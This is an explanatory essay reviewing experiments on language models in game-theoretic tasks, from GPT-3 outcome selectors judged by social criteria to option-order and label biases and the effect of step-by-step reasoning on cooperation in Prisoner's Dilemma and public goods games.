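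There is some evidence that GPT-3 was doing more than this. Its agents answered the equality question correctly in all four games, including the one where the habit gives the wrong answer. They also missed some maximin and Pareto-optimality questions, although the habit gives the right answer to all of them. GPT-3 also completed three of the four definitions correctly. However, the only agent-stage question that the habit gets wrong comes from the Battle of the Sexes, the game used for tuning, so results from the four classic games can't really show whether GPT-3 used the criterion or mostly named outcomes that looked good.

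### What the No Objective baseline compares

Kwon and colleagues included the No Objective baseline, a prompt that mentions no criterion, to isolate the effect of the user's description of the goal. If GPT-3 tended to name attractive outcomes anyway, it should name them in response to this prompt too. The baseline's score of 0.19 seems to rule out that tendency.

But the baseline prompt also leaves out the step-by-step phrase and the unfinished definition. Kwon and colleagues label the unfinished definition as part of the description, which is reasonable. Including the step-by-step phrase in the description is harder to defend, because the phrase has nothing to do with the user's goal. The 42-point difference between the scores is the combined effect of all three changes, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

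The baseline prompt left out the step-by-step phrase, which may have affected its score. Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-3 often invented payoffs that weren't in the game and that its reasoning was incoherent when it chose an answer. When it misread the payoffs, its answers couldn't show which outcomes it would have favoured had it read them correctly. The step-by-step phrase alone might have been enough to get GPT-3 to copy the payoffs correctly. If it had then named the attractive outcomes, it could have scored 0.6 or 0.7 without any criterion, and naming the criterion would have added very little. Nobody tested the phrase without a criterion, so it is also possible that the score would have stayed near 0.19.

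The baseline's question is also ambiguous. "Which option(s) should P1 and P2 select?" can be read as a request for advice to two self-interested players, and a game theorist might answer with the Nash equilibria. Under partial credit, a perfect list of equilibria would score only 0.36, because it includes mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leaves out mutual swerving in Chicken. A low score on this baseline therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model is guessing, although the invented payoffs suggest that GPT-3 wasn't doing anything as sophisticated as looking for equilibria.

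The baseline score also comes from very few replies. The baseline prompt is the same for every criterion, so at temperature 0 GPT-3 should give one reply per game, which the researchers could mark against all four criteria. That would mean four replies with the regular order and four with the scrambled order. No single reply can satisfy every criterion in these games, and the highest possible average is 0.72. Randomly chosen sets would average 0.125, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for four games or about 0.07 for eight. The baseline's score of 0.19 is within one standard deviation of chance either way, which supports Kwon and colleagues' view that the baseline behaved much like random guessing. GPT-3's score of 0.61 is far outside that range.

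So GPT-3 clearly gained something from the full prompt. It's just not clear how much of that came from the name of the criterion.

### What the agent trained on correct answers measures

Kwon and colleagues trained some agents on the correct answers, or the "true reward", without using a language model. These agents scored a perfect 1.0, which measures only the learning method.

The agent has only four choices and each attempt ends after one move, so the learning problem is easy and a perfect score was expected. That score shows that training did not cause the shortfall from 1.0 to 0.88, which must therefore come from GPT-3's answers.

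The comparison matters more in DealOrNoDeal, a harder task, where agents trained on the true reward scored only 0.84 and agents trained on GPT-3's judgments scored 0.8. Most of the shortfall came from the difficulty of learning to negotiate. Kwon and colleagues note that agents trained on the true reward can even do worse than the others, for example when an agent rewarded for competitive bargaining ends too many negotiations without a deal.

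The true-reward agent sets an upper limit on agents' scores, but it can't show whether GPT-3 understood a criterion. The agent trained on fixed attractive outcomes would score within 0.06 of that limit without any knowledge of the criterion.

### Controls that would isolate the criterion

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The simplest addition is a prompt that keeps the step-by-step phrase and the layout but names no criterion. It could end with a neutral opening, such as "The best option is", for GPT-3 to complete. The difference between that score and the score with a criterion would be the effect of naming the criterion. Comparing the full prompt with a version that keeps the criterion but drops the step-by-step phrase would measure the effect of the phrase.

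Without new prompts, researchers could also score each reply against a criterion other than the one the prompt asked about. If a model's answers to the total-welfare question score just as well against the correct answers for maximin, the model may not be distinguishing the two criteria. This test works only in games where the correct answers differ, so swapping total welfare and maximin would reveal almost nothing in the classic games.

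The game with payoffs (8,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (1,7) is much more suitable, because total welfare, equality and maximin each select a different outcome. A model that always gives the same reply could average at most 0.33 under partial credit, compared with 0.72 on the classic games. Researchers can directly check whether changing one word in the question changes the answer, as it should.

One such game is too small a test, but a program could generate hundreds of games with random payoffs and keep those in which the criteria disagree. With four hundred independent questions instead of sixteen, the range of scores that guessing is likely to produce would be about a fifth as wide. Researchers could also tune the prompt on some of the games and test it on the rest.

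The program that generates the games would also need to work out the correct answers, which takes only a few lines of code. It would score 1.0 under every marking rule with almost no computation.

When the criterion is already written as a formula and the payoffs as numbers, the program is a better tool than a language model. A model is more useful when the goal is stated in ordinary words and someone has to work out which formula they describe. A test of that ability would include paraphrases such as "make sure the worse-off player does as well as possible". It would also record the model's definition separately from its final answer, because a wrong definition and an arithmetic slip both lose marks but need different fixes.

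## What changes when the options are reordered or relabelled

A sound selector should pick the same payoffs however the options are ordered or labelled, because the four criteria depend only on the pairs of payoffs and not on letters, action numbers or places in a list. If (2,2) moves from option A to option B, a selector that picked A should now pick B. Let S(x) be the set of places that the selector picks from a list x. For any reordering π, S(πx) should equal πS(x), so that the selected places move with their payoffs.

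The criteria also treat the two players alike. If P1 and P2 exchange payoffs throughout the game, (3,1) becomes (1,3), and a selector that chose (3,1) before should now choose (1,3). When a model's choices break these rules, its score on a single layout depends partly on where the researchers put the right answer.

### The scrambled Chicken prompt

Kwon and colleagues scrambled their games to guard against any preference GPT-3 might have for outcomes in a particular place. Their two Chicken prompts have the same wording and differ only in which payoffs go with which actions:

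| Option | P1's action, P2's action | Regular payoffs | Scrambled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | (2,2) | (3,1) |
| B | 1, 2 | (1,3) | (2,2) |
| C | 2, 1 | (3,1) | (1,3) |
| D | 2, 2 | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The correct answer changes from A and D to B and D for equality, and from A to B for maximin. For total welfare and Pareto-optimality, the correct answer is A, B and C in both versions, because the crash stays at D. So for this pair of prompts, only the equality and maximin questions could show that a model was repeating the letters from the regular version.

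The scrambled game is also no longer Chicken. P1 now does better with action 1 whatever P2 does (3 against 1, or 2 against 0), and P2's best reply is action 2, so the only Nash equilibrium is the outcome with payoffs (2,2). Of the 24 ways to distribute these payoffs among the four cells, only four keep the game Chicken. Scrambling the payoffs makes no difference to a selector that applies the criterion it was given, but it can change the right move for a player. A test of players should therefore rename or reorder the actions without changing the game's structure.

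Scrambling which actions lead to which payoffs lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most criteria and reduced its gain over the baseline by 12 points. Kwon and colleagues suspect the cause is the classic games in the training data. Those games usually pair each payoff with the same actions, so a scrambled version would resemble the training data less.

That's plausible, but a preference for the first option would also lower the score. In the regular Chicken prompt the friendly outcome is option A, as it is in the usual tables for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. If all the regular versions followed the usual tables, a model that always answered A would score 0.63, the same as the fixed answer described earlier. After a random scramble it would average 0.25. A model that had memorised the correct letters would fall further, from 1.0 to about 0.21. GPT-3's score seems to have fallen much less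 than either of these, so neither habit can account for most of its answers, though a weak form of either could still have produced the drop.

Kwon and colleagues don't report two controls that would help separate the explanations. The first is to keep every payoff pair with its usual actions but list the four options in a different order. This would preserve the familiar association, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that an option's position or letter affects the answer. The second is to use games with invented payoffs, which have no usual layout. If familiarity were the whole explanation, accuracy on those games shouldn't depend on the position of the right answer.

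### Two games in sixteen layouts

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of order directly, although its models played the games rather than selecting outcomes. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier and a Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters get 5 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone hare hunter gets 4 while the stag hunter gets 0. The prompts called the actions A and B and did not name the games.

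Each prompt also told the model whether to prioritise the common gain or its own gain, and which of these the other player would prioritise. These four pairs of preferences, combined with two listing orders and two ways to attach the payoffs to the letters, gave 16 configurations of each game. Herr and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. They compared answer-only prompting, which asks for the action without written reasoning, with chain-of-thought prompting.

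They looked for three kinds of bias:

- Positional bias is a change in how often the model picks a letter when the prompt lists the actions in the other order.
- Payoff bias is a change in how often it picks a letter when the payoffs attached to the letters change. In particular, a model may go for the action with the largest possible gain, for itself or for both players, instead of the largest expected gain.
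- Behavioural bias is a change in how often it picks a letter when the preferences in the prompt change.

Payoff bias, as measured here, isn't necessarily a mistake, whereas positional bias always is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer key counts cooperation as correct only if both players put the common gain first, so defection is correct in three cases out of four. A player that followed the key perfectly would pick letter A 25% of the time when A meant cooperating and 75% when A meant defecting, and the test would record a payoff bias.

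Behavioural bias is more clearly a mistake, because each letter stands for the cooperative action equally often. With chain-of-thought prompting in the Stag Hunt, GPT-3.5 picked A 72.5% of the time when told to favour the common gain and B 82.6% of the time when told to favour its own. The model apparently linked the instructions to the letters rather than to the payoffs.

The table below shows how often each model picked whichever action came first, calculated from the choice frequencies that Herr and colleagues report. A model unaffected by order would score 50%.

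| First-listed action chosen | Stag Hunt, answer-only | Stag Hunt, chain-of-thought | Prisoner's Dilemma, answer-only | Prisoner's Dilemma, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 58% | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40% | 41% | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 35% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 39% | 75% | 48% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B strongly favoured the first action when they answered immediately, while GPT-4o favoured the second. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it seemed to favour the letter B rather than a position. It picked B 75% of the time when B came second and 85% of the time when B came first.

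### What the biases cost

To measure the effect on accuracy, Herr and colleagues compared configurations in which a model's bias pulled towards the correct action with configurations in which it pulled away. These are the gaps, in percentage points:

| Drop in accuracy | Stag Hunt, answer-only | Stag Hunt, chain-of-thought | Average | Prisoner's Dilemma, answer-only | Prisoner's Dilemma, chain-of-thought | Average |
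|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 32 | 36.9 | 19.4 | 28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 23.3 | 26.9 | 25 | 4.8 | 27.8 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 | 33.6 | 34 | 36.2 | 31.3 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 22.4 | 28 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 24 |

The averages are differences between two accuracy scores, though the paper reports them as percentages. For Llama-3-8B in the Stag Hunt, the abstract gives 29 and the main text gives 28, which matches the average of the two prompting methods.

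The accuracy figures also depend on a questionable answer key. For a player who wants the greatest combined gain and faces a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the key lists defecting as correct, although cooperating gives a greater total whatever the partner does. For the same player in the Stag Hunt, it lists hunting hare as correct, although hunting stag never gives a lower total. The shares in the first table don't depend on the key, so they are stronger evidence of bias.

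Chain-of-thought prompting weakened the biases in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, though GPT-4o's gap in the Stag Hunt barely changed. It strengthened them in GPT-4-Turbo, where Herr and colleagues report that the effect of bias rose by 247%. That figure averages a rise of about 15% in the Stag Hunt and one of nearly 480% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gap started at only 4.8 points.

GPT-4-Turbo seems to have fitted some of its written reasoning to an option's label. In one Stag Hunt prompt, where both players put their own gain first and B meant hare, it chose B as safer because B guaranteed at least 2 points. When the payoffs were swapped so that B meant stag, it still chose B and called it safer, while noting in the same sentence that the worst case was 0 points.

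Telling GPT-4o the name of the game reduced its biases. In a smaller run of 20 repetitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, its answer-only choices favoured the first-listed action 30% of the time without the name and 50% with it. Herr and colleagues think the name let the model use prior knowledge of the game. This somewhat supports the idea that familiarity helped GPT-3 in the regular layouts. But GPT-4o still showed a strong position bias without the name, even though the Prisoner's Dilemma is very well known.

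### Cooperation or the largest payoff

Earlier studies found that language models cooperate more often than people do. Herr and colleagues argue that the models may just give too much weight to the action that can lead to the largest gain.

The Stag Hunt can't show whether a model favours its own largest payoff, because hunting stag offers both that payoff (5) and the largest total (10). The Prisoner's Dilemma can, because the player's largest payoff (3) comes from defecting and the largest total (4) comes from cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated 72% of the time with answer-only prompting and 60% with chain-of-thought prompting, while GPT-4-Turbo cooperated 43% and 69% of the time. A model that favoured its own largest payoff would mostly have defected, so this explanation fails for GPT-4o, and for GPT-4-Turbo with chain-of-thought prompting. It fits GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B a little better, since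 with chain-of-thought prompting both leaned slightly towards stag in the Stag Hunt and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models may still be attending to the largest total, which is how Herr and colleagues describe the two GPT-4 models. In this game, though, a tendency to cooperate would lead to the same choice. The earlier game with payoffs (8,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (1,7) would distinguish the two explanations. A row player drawn to the largest total would choose Top, hoping for (8,1), while one inclined to cooperate would choose Bottom, hoping for (4,3).

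GPT-4o cooperated more than its instructions justified. Only half the prompts told it to favour the common gain, so cooperating in all of those and no others would have given a rate of 50%. But the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often it cooperated. In the smaller run, GPT-4o's answer-only cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 70% with the original prompt and 38% when the prompt presented the same payoffs as computer code. Neither a stable tendency to cooperate nor a fixed tendency to choose the largest total payoff explains a difference that big.

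Relabelling the options can even reverse the conclusion about whether a model cooperates more than people do. Herr and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions similar to those in a Stag Hunt experiment with people, in which A meant hare and B meant stag. The people chose stag 62% of the time under time pressure and 52.5% of the time without it, while GPT-4o chose it 97.5% of the time. The researchers then swapped the meanings of the letters but kept A first. GPT-4o still picked B 88% of the time, so it chose stag only about 12% of the time.

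### Order and letters in newer models

These models are now old, but order still affects newer ones. Cobben and colleagues had each model play both sides of 180 Coordination scenarios, in which two players do well only if they choose the same option without communicating. With explicit payoffs and the default order, the two choices matched 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Shuffling the options lowered the match rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

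Position bias helps in the default version of this test, because two players who both pick the first option always match. If the shuffling gave the two players independent orders, a pair that always picked the first option would match half the time instead of every time. An average loss of 10.5 points would then mean that the models chose by position in roughly a fifth of the scenarios. They must have chosen by the content of the options in most of the others.

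Because A usually comes first, a preference for the letter A can look like a preference for the first position. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated the two in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated matrix games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They used each model's internal activity to estimate what it had inferred about the opponent, then calculated the best response to that inference. When the best response was labelled A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers permuted the labels, the extra probability followed the letter A rather than the first position. Adding the inference about the opponent to the prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

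Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that the preferred letter varies by model. He used a version of matching pennies, in which one player (Row) earns more by matching the other's choice and the other (Column) earns more by not matching. He wrote 12 variants of every prompt, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders of listing the options.

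When the models answered without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B picked the first-listed action 78.4% of the time. Qwen3.8 27B favoured the first-listed action less strongly (58.7%), but it also chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was called J than when it was called F. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the first-listed action 49.9% of the time, so a test of order alone would have shown no bias. However, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was called Z than when it was called W.

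Reasoning made the payoffs matter more, but the models still tended to pick the first-listed action when two actions were equally good. In one version of the game, Row's two actions are interchangeable, and all six models that Foster tested with reasoning, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked the first-listed action as Row in at least 96% of replies. When he raised one of Row's prizes, the models mostly chose the action with the bigger prize wherever it was listed. Nemotron was an exception as Column, picking the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies even with reasoning.

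Option order matters for selectors because social criteria often produce ties, as with the two shared evenings in the Battle of the Sexes. A selector that must name one of them and breaks ties by position would choose whichever person's favourite was listed first. Each choice would meet the criterion, but if the prompt always listed the row player's favourite first, the column player would never get theirs. None of these experiments tested selectors on ties, so this is an inference from how players behaved.

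### Permuting the options and averaging

To correct for order and label effects, a researcher can ask the same question in several layouts and combine the answers. For a selector with four outcomes, four rotations of the list put every outcome in every position once. Using all 24 orders would be more thorough. After each reply, the researcher translates the letters back into payoffs and counts how often the model named each outcome. For a player with two actions, combining two listing orders with two assignments of the letters gives four prompts.

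Suppose a model always picks the correct outcome when it comes first. Otherwise, it picks the correct outcome half the time and the first option half the time. Over four rotations, it will pick the correct outcome 2.5 times on average and each wrong one 0.5 times, so a vote will usually recover the correct outcome. If the question allows several answers, the researcher can keep every outcome that the model picks in more than half of the layouts.

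Averaging over rotations can't correct a model that ignores the payoffs. If the model always picks the first option, it will pick each outcome once in four rotations, and the vote will be a four-way tie. A tie is still more useful than the result from a single layout, in which the same model might have looked perfectly accurate.

The average alone can also be misleading. In one of Foster's conditions, game theory predicts that Row should choose Top half the time. Gemma 4, answering without reasoning, chose Top in every reply when Top was listed first and in none when it was listed second. Its average was 50%, which matches the prediction, although its choice depended only on the order of the options. Researchers should therefore report the results for each layout next to the average, and how often the model's choice changed when only the layout did.

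## What step-by-step reasoning does to the choice

Asking a question in several layouts can cancel out a model's preference for an answer's position or letter, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out that arithmetic before it answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting can help because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. With answer-only prompting, the first token may be the letter of an option, so the model has to compare all the payoffs before it writes anything. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model can first write that option A's payoffs total 9, then use that number in later steps.

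Early chain-of-thought prompts included worked examples for the model to imitate. Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot version needs only an instruction, such as the step-by-step phrase given to GPT-3. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying even without such an instruction, because their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do so. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) timed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on simple economic games. It took an average of 25.89 seconds per answer, compared with 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o.

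Users can switch reasoning on or off in some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing the same model in both modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, which differ in their training as well as in how long they reason.

### A correct trace for each criterion

The game that separates the criteria has four outcomes, which a prompt might letter A (8,1), B (2,2), C (4,3) and D (1,7). For three of the criteria, a correct trace looks at each outcome once:

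| Criterion | A (8,1) | B (2,2) | C (4,3) | D (1,7) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare: add the payoffs, take the greatest sum | 9 | 4 | 7 | 8 | A |
| Equality: check whether the payoffs match | no | yes | no | no | B |
| Maximin: write the lower payoff, take the greatest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | C |

Pareto-optimality requires comparing the outcomes with each other, and four outcomes make six pairs.

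| Pair | Better for the row player | Better for the column player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (8 against 2) | B (2 against 1) | Both stay |
| A and C | A (8 against 4) | C (3 against 1) | Both stay |
| A and D | A (8 against 1) | D (7 against 1) | Both stay |
| B and C | C (4 against 2) | C (3 against 2) | C rules out B |
| B and D | B (2 against 1) | D (7 against 2) | Both stay |
| C and D | C (4 against 1) | D (7 against 3) | Both stay |

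The Pareto-optimal outcomes are A, C and D.

Only some slips change the answer. In the total-welfare trace, A beats D by only one point, so a model that adds 1 and 7 to get 9 will find a tie and name both, which scores 0 under Kwon and colleagues' rule. The sum for B could be four points too high without changing the answer. In the maximin trace, misreading the 3 in C as a 2 creates a tie with B, and writing down the higher payoff of each pair instead of the lower leads to A.

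The arithmetic for checking equality is trivial, but a model could still go wrong by accepting near equality. Option C may seem fair because it is nearly equal and better for both players than B, but the question requires exact equality.

For Pareto-optimality, the right answer depends on comparing B with C. A model that skips this pair will keep all four outcomes and score 0. A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason, for example by ruling out B because D has a much larger total. D doesn't rule out B, because it is worse for the row player. This mistake would show only in the written trace, since the final letters would be correct.

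Longer reasoning traces leave more room for errors. A game with three actions per player has nine outcomes, so computing total welfare takes nine sums, while checking Pareto-optimality takes 36 comparisons. If a model gets each comparison right 98% of the time, independently, it will get all six comparisons in a two-action game right 89% of the time, but all 36 right only 48% of the time. Its final answers would be right somewhat more often, since many errors don't change the answer.

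### Knowing a definition and applying it

The traces above also depend on the model starting from the right definition. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 write its definitions first, and those of total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality were correct.

GPT-3 defined Rawlsian fairness as "the maxmin value of the game", which confuses the criterion with the payoff that one player can guarantee. It then explained this as the minimum a player could get if the other player maximises their own reward. That isn't quite right even for the maxmin value, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the other player does.

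In Chicken, swerving guarantees 1 and going straight guarantees 0, so the maxmin value is 1. The maximin criterion, however, selects (2,2). A model that calculated the maxmin value correctly and then looked for a 1 in the table would find it in (1,3) and (3,1), neither of which meets the criterion.

The separating game shows the same problem. Top guarantees the row player 2 and Bottom guarantees 1, while Right guarantees the column player 2 and Left guarantees 1. If both players choose the action with the best guarantee, they reach (2,2), but the criterion selects (4,3). More careful reasoning wouldn't help, because every step after the definition is correct.

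GPT-3's wrong definition of maximin doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. Agents trained on its answers did as well on maximin as on Pareto-optimality, which it had defined correctly, so it may not have followed its definition closely. Kwon and colleagues attribute its imperfect accuracy to uneven success at judging whether an outcome meets the criterion.

One way to separate errors in the definition from errors in applying it is to put the correct formula in the prompt, which removes only the first kind.

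Kwon and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without written reasoning on any of the games, so it is unknown how much the reasoning helped GPT-3. Most experiments that vary reasoning make the model a player, and in those, reasoning can have a large effect on cooperation.

### Fifteen steps towards keeping the money

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to contribute all of them to a group project or keep them. The project doubles the points it receives and divides them equally among all four players, including those who kept theirs.

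The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for four people. A contribution of 100 points is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor loses 50 points whatever the others do, but the group's total rises by 100. Everyone ends up with 200 points if all four contribute and with 100 if nobody does.

The prompt explained these rules and asked for a choice. It didn't specify whether GPT-4o should care about its own points or the group's, and it described everything else as uncertain, including the best strategy and any future interaction.

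When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Li and Shirado then had it write a set number of reasoning steps before its conclusion. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

Most of the drop came within the first few steps, which makes sense because the comparison of payoffs is short. In one five-step chain, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the consequences of each choice and compared them. The last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o supplied that goal itself, since it wasn't in the prompt. This single example doesn't show how often the other chains did the same.

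Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, again with 100 trials each. The payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma are 100 times those used here.

| Cooperation rate | Prisoner's Dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
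| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row compares a single model with reasoning switched off and on, and its cooperation barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without built-in reasoning. So the large gaps for OpenAI's and Google's models may partly reflect other differences in training. The test with GPT-4o's written chains of reasoning avoids this problem, and it shows that reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation in at least one model.

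The effect also built up over repeated play. In groups of four that played ten rounds, earnings averaged 3,932 points when all the players were GPT-4o and 740 when all were o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, keeping its own points while sharing in what the others contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. An o1 player could earn more than its partners but less than a GPT-4o player in a group without o1.

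### A public goods game with rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model a longer version of the game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 points and chose between two groups, one of which let members reward and punish each other. Each agent then contributed 0 to 20 points to its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. In a group of seven, a contributor got back only 0.23 points for each point contributed.

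Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 points to keep or spend. For each point spent, a member could give another member one point or take three away. If nobody spent these points, each member would earn 52 points per round with full cooperation and 40 with no contributions.

The table counts a contribution of 5 points or fewer as free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others from five.

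| Model | Mean contribution | Free-riding | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 43.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7% | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 |

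The first four are traditional models and the rest are reasoning models. The traditional models contributed more and never free-rode, which fits Li and Shirado's results. But DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in their one-shot games, while it contributed most of its points here, where it could see earlier rounds and almost always joined the group with sanctions.

o3-mini is an exception to the general pattern that more reasoning leads to less giving. Its contributions rose with its reasoning effort, but its payoffs fell. It also punished more relative to how often it rewarded, and each punishment destroys four points, one from the punisher and three from the target. More reasoning therefore improved its results when measured by contributions but worsened them when measured by total welfare. The high-effort result is from a single run, so the trend could be partly luck.

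Putting reasons into words evidently doesn't make a model selfish by itself. All the models, including the traditional ones, had to justify their decisions, and some agents still became more cooperative over time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the justifications. They found that agents whose cooperation grew were 63.4 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than those whose cooperation collapsed. The defecting agents more often cited Nash equilibria and the benefits of free-riding.

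Some of the cooperative reasoning was also doubtful. One of Llama's justifications was that contributing all 20 points would raise the project's earnings and therefore Llama's own payoff. This was wrong, because in a group of seven, a member who contributes 20 points gets back less than 5 from the project. The justification also included the possibility that contributing would influence the other members' rewards and punishments, which could have made up the difference. A model that calculated its own payoff more accurately might contribute less without being more selfish.

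### When thinking about the partner helps

Reasoning had a better effect in a study where the players mainly needed to coordinate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. If both players chose GPT-4's favourite event, GPT-4 got 10 and its partner got 7. If both chose the partner's favourite, GPT-4 got 7 and the partner got 10. If they chose differently, neither got anything.

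One partner was a program that alternated between the two events, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two chose the same event in only half the rounds. This was a poor strategy even for a selfish player. GPT-4 earned 50 points over ten rounds, but it would have earned 85 by following the program's pattern, which would also have raised the program's score from 35 to 85.

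GPT-4 could recognise the alternating pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, its predictions followed the alternation from round 5, or from round 3 when it predicted the same game as an outside observer. Yet it didn't use this knowledge when it chose its own action. Similarly, GPT-3 could define Pareto-optimality but still misjudged the outcomes.

One remedy is social chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4 first predicts the other player's move and then uses that prediction to choose its own. With this prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched rose from 50% to 80%.

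The method was also tested with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with the version that made predictions first. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants matched GPT-4's choice more often and scored higher when it made predictions first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the predictions slightly increased mutual cooperation, but participants' scores did not clearly change. The small increase is evidence against the claim that reasoning always pushes players towards defection when their interests conflict.

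### Goals, predictions and payoffs

Reasoning may mainly help a model pursue whatever goal it has adopted, which would explain these results. In the public goods game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, correct arithmetic can support either choice: a selfish player should keep its points, while one who wants the greatest total should contribute. In the Battle of the Sexes, matching a predictable partner is better for both the player and the pair, so selfish and considerate players both have reason to do it.

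On this view, the studies that found less cooperation didn't specify a goal, and many models pursued their own payoff by default. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models' immediate answers generous, and that reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive approach from games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They haven't tested this explanation.

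The account is weak because it can explain almost any result. If a model cooperates after reasoning, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, one can always say that it had adopted a cooperative goal. Testing the account requires fixing the goal in advance by naming it in the prompt, then switching reasoning on and off. Herr and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, but the position and label biases they found keep it from being a clean test.

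Reasoning may also change the goal itself. Li and Shirado included the Dictator Game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say. Keeping everything obviously earns the most points, and there is no partner's move to predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41 points on average with extended thinking off and 32 with it on. The other three reasoning models also gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts. If reasoning only helped a model find the best way to reach a fixed goal, it should have made no difference in a game this simple. Reasoning seems to make at least some models put more weight on their own payoff.

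### Newer models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested eight newer models and GPT-4o in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples per setting. The newer models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. This fits the idea that models trained to reason pursue their own payoff unless the prompt gives them a reason not to, but the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

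The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the newer models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they hadn't become more generous. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for total welfare was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the models argued more often that a player who reasons the same way will make the same choice.

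Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability p and otherwise defects, which was the most common assumption in the models' reasoning. With the payoffs used here, cooperating earns 2 if the other player matches and 0 if not, for an average of 2p. Defecting always earns 1, because the other player defects in both cases. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 1/2. In a few traces, the assumption was instead that a player who doesn't match makes the opposite choice. Defecting then earns an average of p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, and the threshold rises to 3/4.

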